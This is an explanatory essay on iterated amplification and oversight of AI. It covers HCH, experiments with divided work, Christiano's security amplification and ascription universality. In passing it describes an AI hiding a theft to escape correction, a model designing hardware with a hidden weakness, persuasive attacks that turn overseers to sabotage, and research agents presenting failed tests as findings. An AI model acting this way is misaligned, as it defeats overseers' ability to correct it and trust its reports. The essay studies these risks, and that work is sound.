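Hubinger assumes that a person can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and that training produces a perfect model. One reader of his post objected that nobody can multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P, and that people can solve small cases of problems that are very hard in general. Another argued that no physical machine could be the perfect model, since it would have to solve problems that no machine could solve in practice. Arguments that the perfect model is safe might then not apply to any model people could build. Hubinger replied that the proofs are "something like analogies" that help to show how powerful the methods are in theory. Irving and colleagues had also called their results only analogies.

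Even if we accept the idealisations, the results concern correct answers, which may not be answers that anybody can recognise as correct. Hubinger counts a method as reaching a class if a person has a strategy that makes the perfect model right about every problem in the class. He says that the person need not be able to verify the result. In the formula, the copy at the top has good grounds for its answer if it trusts the work of the other fourteen. It has not seen why the statement is true, though with so few cases it could easily check.

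The proofs also assume that the program already exists. Another reader noted that a program which ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's last theorem runs very quickly, so by this measure the task is easy. Strong HCH could just as easily run a program that prints an excellent textbook on general relativity, but somebody would first have to write that program, which amounts to writing the book. With shared memory, length alone never stops a team from carrying out a procedure, but the team still has to find the right procedure.

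### Running a method without knowing its purpose

Yudkowsky's objection is based on this gap. He imagined copies who knew only arithmetic at the start of a day and could understand algebra by the end, and asked how they would ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. The slopes of the error show which way to change each number, and the second derivatives show how those slopes will change as the numbers do. The table of all the second derivatives, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. Hessian-free optimisation uses second-derivative information without writing out this table.

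Suppose the error is x² + 3y², so its slopes are 2x and 6y. At the point (1, 1) the slopes are 2 and 6. A tenth of a step in the direction (1, 2) leads to (1.1, 1.2), where the slopes are 2.2 and 7.2. The differences are 0.2 and 1.2, and dividing them by 0.1 gives 2 and 12. The full table gives the same two numbers for this direction.

Anyone who can subtract and divide can do the last part, so the copies could run the method if somebody gave them the rules. Yudkowsky chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let them understand it well enough to use it in a design, as acceleration does for second derivatives. He admitted the example was a little dated, because nobody used the method any more. He did not see how the copies could invent it except by operating a machine that runs an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities like a person's. The AGI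 would do the inventing, and the copies would be like an immortal dog trained to work the machine.

Yudkowsky thought this would be fatal for safety because a person's good intentions apply only to what that person understands. Kind people who subtract slopes all day to train a neural network can't tell whether it will find tumours or help somebody defraud pensioners. Letting them break the rules would not help, since they don't know which changes would improve the outcome. Christiano had once described to him a team whose members live for a day and pass round other members' telephone numbers, and none of them knows the overall picture. Yudkowsky did not see how the members' decency could affect what such a team does as a whole.

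The same problem can arise without advanced mathematics. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of copies proposes increasing the number of views. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times. Both groups do their assigned jobs, but revenue doesn't increase. The FAQ lists as an open problem whether people can safely divide every task they care about without in effect building an AGI "out of human transistors".

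### Understanding each step or following the rules

These examples create a dilemma for defenders of amplification, who expect the team's output to be good because human judgement goes into each step. If every copy acts only on what it understands, that judgement is present throughout, but the team may be unable to write the textbook, because some steps need more background than a copy can acquire in a day. If copies follow rules they don't understand, the team can carry out any computation, but whether the result is good depends on who chose the rules, since malicious copies following the same rules would produce the same result. The proof that strong HCH can do anything uses copies of this second kind, so it doesn't show that what they do will be good.

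Christiano accepted that if well-meaning copies carried out an optimisation that none of them would want, his project would be "back to square one". The most promising way to avoid that is to separate following a rule from checking it. A pupil doing long multiplication doesn't need to know why carrying works, as long as somebody does. Similarly, one copy could spend its day working out why a rule for slopes is correct, then store the rule with a note on when to use it. Thousands of others could then apply the rule without understanding it, and the result would still depend on human judgement, because the first copy used that judgement in accepting the rule.

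People can even check some reasoning about things they have never heard of. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Suppose we know that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A reader with no idea what these words mean can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether somebody could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. They also considered a judge who faces a hundred statements and can follow only three at a time. In theory that is enough, but they thought people judging this way may make more mistakes.

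This answers the dilemma in cases where people can state the rules exactly. A team could probably check the textbook's equations. But as Irving and colleagues say, human reasoning constantly uses complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. Many books compare space-time to a rubber sheet with a heavy ball on it. An author has to understand both the theory and a particular reader to decide whether this comparison will help them or give them a wrong idea that confuses them in the next chapter, and there is no rule for a copy to apply.

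Another reply is that people can understand the purpose of a method without understanding the method. A hospital director who has never heard of the Hessian can know that a network is meant to find tumours, and can forbid other uses. Ought proposes a command that lets copies inspect the whole tree of questions, including the questions above their own. The copies who counted each view three times could then have found out that the operator wanted revenue. But Ought also sees that this may be circular, because reasoning about an enormous tree of which nobody sees more than a small part is probably hard for the same reasons that the original task was hard. The team may need to have mastered divided work before it can inspect divided work for faults. Even a director who knows what the network is for may not notice that it has learned to recognise which scanner took the picture.

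The trained assistants in a real team would also change from round to round. After many rounds, an assistant might have learned calculus from the team's earlier answers, and could use immediately what a human copy would need weeks to read. Some member of the team would then understand general relativity after all. But an assistant that merely imitates the team can learn the theory only if earlier teams could work it out, so the original difficulty remains.

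An assistant trained on the team's scores could learn the theory in some other way and write the book itself, so the team would only have to judge it. People who don't know the subject could do part of this. A copy could read a summary of the first six chapters, study the seventh and try the exercises, and its results would show whether the chapter teaches well. But a book that taught a false theory of gravity clearly would also pass this test, so other copies would have to examine the reasons given for the theory.

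The dilemma is therefore less strict than it first looks, because a team can use rules that most of its members don't understand as long as some member has checked each one. The complexity results can't settle how much demanding work can be done this way. The experiments Christiano proposed to Yudkowsky would not have included Hessian-free optimisation itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Christiano thought teams could manage things that looked even harder to him, but he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would find them harder.

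## What experiments with divided work have shown

Experiments on divided work have used much easier tasks than writing a textbook on general relativity, partly because researchers need some way to tell whether the result is good. They have none if nobody can recognise good behaviour. They usually deal with this by giving the workers less than the examiner has, such as less time, only part of a text, or no access to an answer that the examiner already knows. A team that does well under these conditions has produced something that no member could have recognised as good alone. It is still unknown whether the team would also do well when no examiner knows better.

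### A program in place of the person

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran experiments on five mathematical puzzles, with a short program in place of the human. The assistant X never received the correct answers, but the program could look up single facts, such as whether a line joins two points.

In one puzzle, a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way each time, and the task is to find where a given card ends up after, say, 12 shuffles. The program queries X for the card's position after six shuffles, then for where a card in that position ends up after six more. For 13 shuffles, it also looks up the effect of a single shuffle. Once X can find positions after six shuffles, the program can use it to find them after 12.

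| Puzzle | Question | How the program divided it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where does an item end up after up to 63 shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of a variable that depends on earlier ones? | Find the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Pattern search | What do the values of all strings that fit a pattern add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
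| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Shortest route | How many steps lead from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask how far remains | 24,000 |

X, the model trained by amplification, learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. OpenAI explained that the aim was to match direct training with less information. Direct training took tens of millions of correct answers, while the program standing in for a person had to act at most 24,000 times. That difference would matter a great deal if a person were doing the program's job.

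The result is some evidence against Yudkowsky's worry that a system learning from its own amplified answers has nothing to keep it from going wrong. In the route puzzle, X began by guessing. The program took a suggested first step from X, sometimes tried a random neighbouring point as well, and kept whichever seemed closer to the goal. Repeating this was enough to turn guesses into correct routes. But the program also looked up facts that kept X's answers accurate, and its method of dividing each puzzle was correct from the start. A team comparing two transit systems would have neither advantage. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks. The experiments also required no human judgement, and a computer could check every answer.

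### People who have only minutes

A game called relay programming puts real people in roughly the position of the copies in HCH. A team works on a programming problem, and each player has ten minutes before handing over to somebody new by email. One suggested problem is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five cubes, counting itself. For example, the digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to make two other cubes, 384³ and 405³.

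The person who proposed the game estimated a 75 per cent chance of solving this alone in five hours, or thirty shifts. The first player might list three approaches, ask later players to spend a shift on each and write a short report, and ask another player to choose between them. But most of the difficulty is in noticing that two numbers are rearrangements of each other exactly when their digits, sorted from lowest to highest, are the same. All three cubes above give 01234566. A player who notices this can explain it in a sentence, and the next player can write the program in minutes. More reports may not help if every player misses it.

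The game's inventor guessed that building the visible part of a web application in ten-minute shifts would take less than twice the usual work, because the order of the jobs is obvious. The inventor also guessed that translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation software would probably be impossible, however many copies took part. That comparison may be unfair, since the inventor would also need a long time to translate the sentence alone. These are only guesses, useful mainly for choosing which tasks to try.

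Waiting for answers to subquestions also causes a practical problem in trials with real people. If the clock stops during the wait, the worker gets extra time to think. If a new worker takes over instead, as Ought preferred, the team loses everything the previous worker understood but didn't write down. A trial might therefore fail only because the notes were bad.

In a 2019 experiment, forecasters predicted how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in books, would assess statements about the industrial revolution, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate had favoured industry more than continental Europe's had. She then assessed a random sample of the statements. Because the forecasters didn't know which ones she would assess, they had a reason to predict all of them carefully. In principle, she could assess a handful and the predictions could stand in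 for her judgement on hundreds more.

Forecasters recruited through the organisers' own networks did well, with an average score about equal to giving a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happens. Paid workers from an online platform did badly, with a score roughly equal to giving that event a 5 per cent chance. Money spent on the better group reduced uncertainty about 72 per cent as much as money spent on Van Nostrand's own research, so the method's advantage was in scale rather than cost. Van Nostrand also saw some of the forecasters' comments before reaching her verdicts, which may have drawn her towards their predictions.

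This experiment is closer to distillation than to amplification, because the crowd learned to predict a slower judge. It also could not have revealed good judgement that she would not recognise, because forecasters were scored on agreement with her. A forecaster who knew that she would reject a true statement would have lost points for predicting that she would accept it.

### Summaries judged by people who had not read the book

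Summarising a novel is closer to the kind of task amplification is meant for. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to do this, supervised by people who had not read the novels. A fixed rule cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised the summaries in groups, and repeated this until only one summary was left. Each round shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. With a factor of seven, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to about 14,000 words, then 2,000, then 300.

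People wrote some summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of summaries the model had written. They had to read only the short text that the model was summarising at that point. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost more than fifty times as much per example, because someone would have had to read each book.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the forty most popular books of 2020, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on more than 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 on more than 15 per cent. Some human summaries scored no higher, but the model's were clearly worse on average.

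The readers who rated the summary of the whole book could tell whether it was accurate, unlike the people who supervised the training. The experiment therefore tested whether many small judgements can replace the judgement of someone who has read the whole book. It found that they partly can, at least when the main obstacle is reading time.

The model also misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. It had only that passage to go on, and reported a proposal of marriage. The summaries tended to read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, from a model trained only to imitate people, mentions that a woman called Laura has cancer but never explains her connection to the book.

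Some of these faults come from the division itself. A clue that looks trivial in the second chapter of a detective story may be left out of the first summary, and later rounds never go back to the original text. Growing resentment between two characters may be the main theme of a book but appear only in twenty small details, none of which deserves a place in a chapter summary. People judged each summary only against the text it summarised, and the training passed no reward from one summary to another, so the model was not rewarded for keeping a detail that would matter later. Summaries of whole books scored much lower than the summaries at any single stage, because they contained mistakes from every stage.

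Further training did not solve this. Training on the whole tree of summaries did no better than training on its first branch, and the last model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble because its own errors changed the texts it worked from.

The experiment also offers evidence on whether to train a model to imitate a team or to satisfy it. For short passages, training on 10,000 human summaries and 10,000 comparisons produced a much better model than training on 20,000 human summaries, and people could make a comparison in a third of the time it took to write a summary. This supports Hubinger's expectation that scoring a model's output takes it further than imitation, but only for passages that the scorer could read in full.

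### What voting can and cannot repair

Ought pointed out that the more workers a divided task uses, the more likely it is that at least one of them fails. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a 1,000-step task finishes without a failure only about 0.004 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). A team therefore has to become more reliable as it takes on longer tasks, and making it more reliable is called reliability amplification. The simplest method is to give the same step to several copies of a worker and let them vote.

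If each copy is right 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers, a majority of three copies is right 89.6 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and a majority of five 94.2 per cent. These figures hold only if the copies err independently. If they all err on the same questions, a hundred copies are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

Voting can even make answers less reliable. If each copy has a 40 per cent chance of being right about a particular question, a majority vote has a 35.2 per cent chance of being right with three copies and 31.7 per cent with five. The same problem arises with good behaviour that no individual would recognise as good, because each copy is likely to misjudge it. In the small game with moves A, B and C, if C looked bad to every copy, a vote would reject it however many copies took part. Once somebody had divided the question about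 C into questions about the later positions, voting would make the answers to those more reliable.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far voting can go when it is already known how to divide the task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out all the moves themselves could handle five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

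Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate calls of a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. A call received the winning strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. Calls continued until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

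pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, the chances for the whole task are as follows.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically none |
| 2 | 1 in about 9,800 | Practically none |
| 3 | 1 in about 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The model's actual error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so a lead of three was enough. The system made at least three calls for every move, more than three million in total, and solved the puzzle without an error.

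The errors also had to be nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, it never failed on the same position both times. But in the full run, it failed on some positions much more often than chance would explain, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confused reasoning, so they discarded them instead of repairing them. This removed some of the shared errors.

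The single models that failed did not have three million calls, so this experiment did not compare a team with a single model at equal cost. Meyerson and colleagues do compare the costs in theory. By their formula, asking each call for 1,000 moves instead of one would cost more than 10,000 times as much for the same reliability if p is 0.99, because a call then contributes a correct vote only if all 1,000 moves are right. This calculation does not cover a single model that corrects itself along the way or, as they acknowledge, one that writes a short program to solve the puzzle. They wanted to know whether models can carry out a long plan, which they deliberately separated from the ability to think of one.

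The experiment shows that a team can do an extremely long job reliably if each worker can easily see what to do next. It did not require anyone to recognise unfamiliar good behaviour, because a person who knows the strategy can check any move in seconds and a computer can check the whole solution.

Meyerson and colleagues also expect such narrow steps to make AI safer, because a call given only one small job has little opportunity to collude with other calls or do harm. But the copies who raised a YouTube video's view count by counting each view three times also had a narrow job. Narrow jobs limit what a malicious worker can do, but they don't correct a bad plan and may make it harder for a worker to notice one.

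### Research without a known division

Much of the work in open-ended research is finding the plan. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the kind it can handle.

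Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and separate credit for running experiments. It could delegate work to other copies of the model, including one that reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, marked the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, and the authors rejected both without hesitation.

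The agents' early ideas were similar to the authors' own. But the agents then went wrong by testing these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropping the ones that failed and presenting the failures as findings. The agent working on the tables question tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which one author called "a huge leap". The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but settled on the first method after five hours.

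Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. They did not see what further work was worth doing, which fits Wentworth's claim that extra copies are little use if nobody knows what to ask them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data, so bad faith does not explain the result.

The agents were better at finding faults than at correcting them. The reviewing copy never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It objected, much as the human author did, that six failed attempts do not show that nothing works. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers.

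This might be promising for approval-based amplification, where the team only has to score the work, because a reviewer that reliably rejects bad papers could help train a model to write better ones. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and the new system failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan further trials with newer models.

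Their method would also give a low mark to an agent's paper that was good in ways the authors could not see. That probably did not happen here, because the authors gave clear reasons and the faults are easy to understand. But even a high mark would have shown only that AI can do research that experts recognise as good.

### What the successful tasks have in common

In the clearest successes, someone who already understood the task had worked out how to divide it. Christiano and colleagues wrote the program that split the puzzles, and Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy into every prompt. The agents that formalised Fermat's last theorem had a known proof to work from. The agents doing open research had to find a promising line of work themselves, and they failed at that step.

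Each piece of these tasks also needed very little information from the others. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next copy needs only the strategy, the last move and the position of twenty disks, even after half a million moves. But a summary of chapter 2 of a book is a poor substitute for the chapter, because its writer doesn't know what will matter by chapter 30.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let the copies work out how to divide problems themselves. Some copies propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising. But schools teach how to divide that task (47 × 86 is 47 × 80 plus 47 × 6), and the method probably appeared many times in the copies' training data. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide, or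 whose division would take too much computation to find.

Most of the successes were on tasks that one person could check with enough time or a suitable program. They don't show that a team can work with an idea too large for any one member to grasp, use knowledge that nobody can put into words, or arrive at values its members don't yet hold.

The method of Kirgis and colleagues could provide a harder test, because the answer is in an unpublished paper and the AI cannot look it up. Researchers could give the same question to a team of copies and to a single model with the same total computation, let the team decide how to divide the work, and repeat the test with larger teams. If the team did better than the single model, and larger teams did better still, defenders would have the trend that Shah agreed their hopes depend on.

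## Knowledge that cannot be broken into steps

A person can know something without being able to break it into steps. The most extreme case is Christiano's random function f, whose values a team can learn only by reading whole strings of bits to the person who knows it. At one bit per second, a copy of that person with one day (86,400 seconds) cannot hear a string of 86,401 bits. Splitting the string between two copies would not help, because f is random and its values for the two parts give no information about its value for the whole.

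Real skills are less extreme, since half a sentence usually reveals something about the other half. Amplification depends on how much of a skill remains after a team divides the task.

### Translating without seeing the sentence

Wei Dai suggested translation as a test case. Someone who learned to translate by reading many English phrases alongside their French versions may be able to use that knowledge only by translating. Suppose a character in a novel says "Could you close the window?" French has a familiar and a formal word for "you", and several ways of asking that differ in warmth. A translator who has followed the scene picks one without deliberating. A team could ask whether the speakers are friends and look up the rule for "you", but it would have more trouble with the warmth, because the translator never learned a rule for it.

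Christiano accepted this, but in *Universality and security amplification* he proposed to keep dividing such tasks so that no translator ever looks at a whole sentence. He admitted that the translations would get worse. After enough rounds the system might know no French at all, and he proposed that it then rely on outside sources, such as dictionaries and human translators.

Dai asked how a team might manage without such help. Christiano sketched a scheme that turns the text into its meaning, then puts that meaning into the other language. One copy tries every way of cutting a sentence in two. For each cut, it asks other copies for the plausible meanings of each part, then asks which pairs of meanings fit together. Dai had supplied an ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. It could mean that some of the children fidgeted, or that the children tended to fidget.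 Christiano's sketch found the first meaning. He said the team would have to go much deeper to find the second, and might need to search a very large collection of texts for similar constructions.

Dai then raised an objection that applies well beyond translation. At the time, machine learning could produce a fair translator from pairs of sentences, but not a system that worked out translations from the principles of linguistics. The team's approach to translation therefore required a skill that was harder to learn than translation. Christiano agreed that this limits iterated amplification in general. The example is dated, because language models can now both translate and discuss grammar, but the same problem could arise with any skill that machines learn from examples before they can explain it.

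Correcting mistakes is also harder. If customers send back bad translations, ordinary training adjusts every part of a neural network a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. In a tree of thousands of subquestions, somebody has to find which answer caused the error. A participant in the discussion suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, at each step down the tree, how the answers below would have had to differ. That might work if one wrong answer caused the mistake, but it is less promising if all the copies share a false belief about grammar, because they would use the same belief to look for the fault.

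### An overseer who sees very little

Christiano's reason for forbidding translators to read sentences was security. He worried about attacks, his term for messages that make a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the team. Voting doesn't protect against an argument that persuades every copy of that person.

This is why Christiano wanted copies to see only simple questions. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity k_A, and people can divide any question into simpler ones until they reach some basic level k₀. If k₀ is lower than k_A, the team can divide every dangerous question into harmless ones before anybody reads it. An attack on the team would then have to be more complex than an attack on one person. If every round brought the same gain, attacks would eventually become too complex for anyone to find. Christiano later added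 that meta-execution, his scheme for dividing questions, could not achieve this on its own.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ simple questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, and quite unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would begin. The lower figure is small enough to test. At one question every 30 seconds, ten testers would each get through about 200,000 a year, or two million in total. Christiano guessed that testers deliberately looking for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a year of their work might be equivalent to testing 100 million random questions.

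*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls a person who works under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. This overseer can receive only inputs from a fixed, finite set and has to pass everything else on unread, whereas a high-bandwidth overseer can look at as much of the material as fifteen minutes or a day allows.

| What the overseer sees | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
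|---|---|---|
| Pixels in sixteen shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of ordinary English | 10 | 38 |
| Words in any order from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |

With so few inputs, a lookup table of the person's answers could replace the person. Filling in 10⁸ answers at 30 seconds each would take about 400 working years, which is possible for a large company. So anyone who doubts that consulting a fixed table a huge number of times could produce a good translation or a wise decision should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

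Part of the appeal of iterated amplification is that the AI learns to reason as people do, with their common sense and their feel for a situation. But people apply those abilities to a whole case. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* concludes that with a low-bandwidth overseer, people would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn from that. They would need a safe way to divide tasks, and even philosophical questions, before training began. Christiano was less definite, and thought that if amplification works well, it is about as likely to rest on a small set of basic questions that people understand as on a messy set learned from human behaviour.

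The restriction is meant to guard against attacks, and an overseer who reads whole sentences loses much less. Christiano thought it might also be possible to use such an overseer and deal with the weaknesses by testing the final trained model for bad behaviour. But some judgements depend on far more than a sentence, such as the feel of a whole novel or of thousands of past negotiations, and even an overseer with a day to spend sees only a fragment of that material.

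### Recognising a cat one pixel at a time

Vision seems even harder than translation to divide among a team, since people recognise a cat at once but can say little about how. Christiano responded with a game in which two debaters who can see a picture try to convince a judge who can't see it about what it shows. One debater claims that it shows a cat, because it has pointy ears. If the other denies this, the first makes a simpler claim, for instance that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at that pixel.

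Christiano had played three rounds of debate and believed that the honest debater wins quite easily. Each dispute about the whole picture turns into a dispute about something smaller, and he argued that an amplified team could work up the same tree of claims, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried a much simpler version in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small trained classifier, identified 59.4 per cent of the digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and 88.9 per cent when two opposing programs chose the pixels. The experiment shows that a judge can gain a lot from a few well-chosen details. It doesn't show that a team can reproduce sight from them, because the programs made no claims about lines or curves. A later project, *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, set out to test whether the opposition matters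 by comparing debate with a single adviser that picks all the pixels.

The game works when the facts about pixels settle the claim. Two debaters who agree about every pixel can hardly disagree about whether two lines meet at 60 degrees. But they could agree about every pixel of a face and still disagree about whether its smile is forced. One of them may be right because of long experience with faces, and the judge may have no smaller disputed claim to check.

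Each debater sees the whole picture and only has to defend a conclusion already reached, whereas a team that works upwards from the pixels has to reach the conclusion itself, even though each copy sees only a patch of grey. This again favours training a model for the team's approval, because the model can look at the whole picture and the team only has to examine its claims.

### Whether being helpful is also a skill of this kind

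Dai worried most about losing the knowledge that makes the method safe. A helpful assistant has to work out what a request means, understand the person who made it, and weigh the request against that person's other wishes. People learn to do this from experience and could not write down how. If dividing the work among a team loses the translator's feel for a sentence, it may also lose the assistant's feel for a person. Dai expected the resulting overseer to take everything too literally and not notice when a request is ambiguous.

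Dai saw the same choice if the team tried to learn about people from outside sources, as Christiano had suggested for French. The team might take in an attack along with a large piece, such as a long conversation, but it would lose the information it was looking for if it took in only small pieces. He also asked what the team would then contribute, since one could train a model directly on the outside sources.

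Christiano replied that much of this depends on the system's ability. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly robs a bank because it doesn't realise its user would object. Christiano thought a competent system would avoid this mistake. He was more concerned that the system should never act to escape correction, for example by hiding the theft because the user would stop it. He hoped that a system that stayed correctable could recover from its other mistakes.

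Even this takes more than good sense from each copy. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a team that asks what the user wants, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they lead the team to maximise its own rough description of what the user wants, and a user who objects to the result becomes an obstacle. Christiano said in the discussion that the team should instead ask what it ought to do, given that the description is only its best guess. He did not expect copies to notice such differences through good sense alone, and thought researchers would first have to understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem.

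This is an important concession. It means that one piece of knowledge has to become explicit, however much of the rest can stay implicit.

### Being better informed than the system one judges

The team needs only enough knowledge to judge the AI it is training. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define how much is enough, using a criterion that Christiano called ascription universality. He chose the awkward name partly to show that it was provisional.

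The definition starts from beliefs. We can find out what the overseer believes by asking. Many computations can't answer questions, so we ascribe beliefs to them based on what they do. If we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves how highly it rates a pawn. Different assumptions lead us to ascribe different beliefs, and Christiano wanted the overseer to be better informed than the computation on every reasonable way of ascribing them. He left "reasonable" undefined, but the ascription must not do the difficult reasoning itself. For example, if a program answers "yes" to everything, it would be unreasonable to credit it with knowing that Fermat's last theorem is true.

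To compare two sets of beliefs, let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for those we ascribe to the computation. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

The left side is our best estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is our best guess, given Φ, at the overseer's estimate of X. If the two are always equal, nothing we could learn about the computation's beliefs would make us depart from the overseer's estimate.

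Suppose an overseer expects a cable on a bridge to last 300 months before it fails, and we learn that a model's behaviour makes sense only if the model expects 40. If the overseer dominates the model, we still expect 300, because we are confident that the overseer has already taken into account whatever led the model to expect 40. If we instead move our estimate towards 40, we think the model may have picked up something the overseer missed.

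No fixed overseer could dominate every computation, so Christiano gives each computation C its own overseer, A[C], which has somewhat more resources than C and possibly access to C's inner workings. A family of such overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. This would be useful if, for example, a model designed a computer with a hidden weakness. The overseer would have any basis the model had for expecting the weakness to work, and so could reject the design.

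The definition depends on whose expectations 𝔼 describes. The equality fails if we know anything the overseer doesn't. Limiting a low-bandwidth overseer to ten words at a time discards knowledge that people can use only on longer inputs, so the overseer can't be universal from our point of view. Christiano suggested judging it from a more ignorant point of view. He thought we should be fairly reassured if someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to turn out well, although the AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen. He admitted that this risks begging the question, because somebody has to decide whether the more ignorant view is good enough.

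### Why the overseer may not ignore what works

The criterion might seem easy to meet. We have no particular reason to trust a model's clever shortcut if we can't follow it, so the overseer could apparently ignore the shortcut and keep our trust.

But a rule's past success gives us a reason to trust it, even if we have no idea how it works. Suppose a program searches through millions of rules, keeps one that has labelled a large set of pictures correctly, and applies it to a new picture. We can expect the new label to be right. If the overseer ignores the rule, our estimate will move away from the overseer's when we hear what the rule implies, and the equality fails. So the overseer has to learn everything that a successful rule implies about the subject.

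*Towards formalizing universality* considers how hard this would be for three kinds of rule. In each case, the overseer can see the examples on which the rule worked well.

The easiest case is a rule that works by deduction, perhaps from an axiom such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying." The overseer can follow each step and calculate how well the axiom explains the past examples. Suppose the axiom initially seemed to have a one in a thousand chance of being true, and each of twenty past examples is twice as likely if it is true as if it is false. Together, the examples multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, so the axiom is now about a thousand times more likely to be true than false. The overseer can then adopt the axiom and use it to reach the same conclusions as the rule.

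A rule may instead work by simulation. Suppose it predicts what will happen in a room containing Alice and Bob by tracking every atom. The simulation might imply that Alice is about to lose her temper, but nothing in a list of atoms is labelled "temper". The overseer has to search for a bridging hypothesis, which translates arrangements of atoms into facts about people. It can test a candidate by checking whether the translation fits what it already knows about Alice and Bob. Christiano hoped that this search would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

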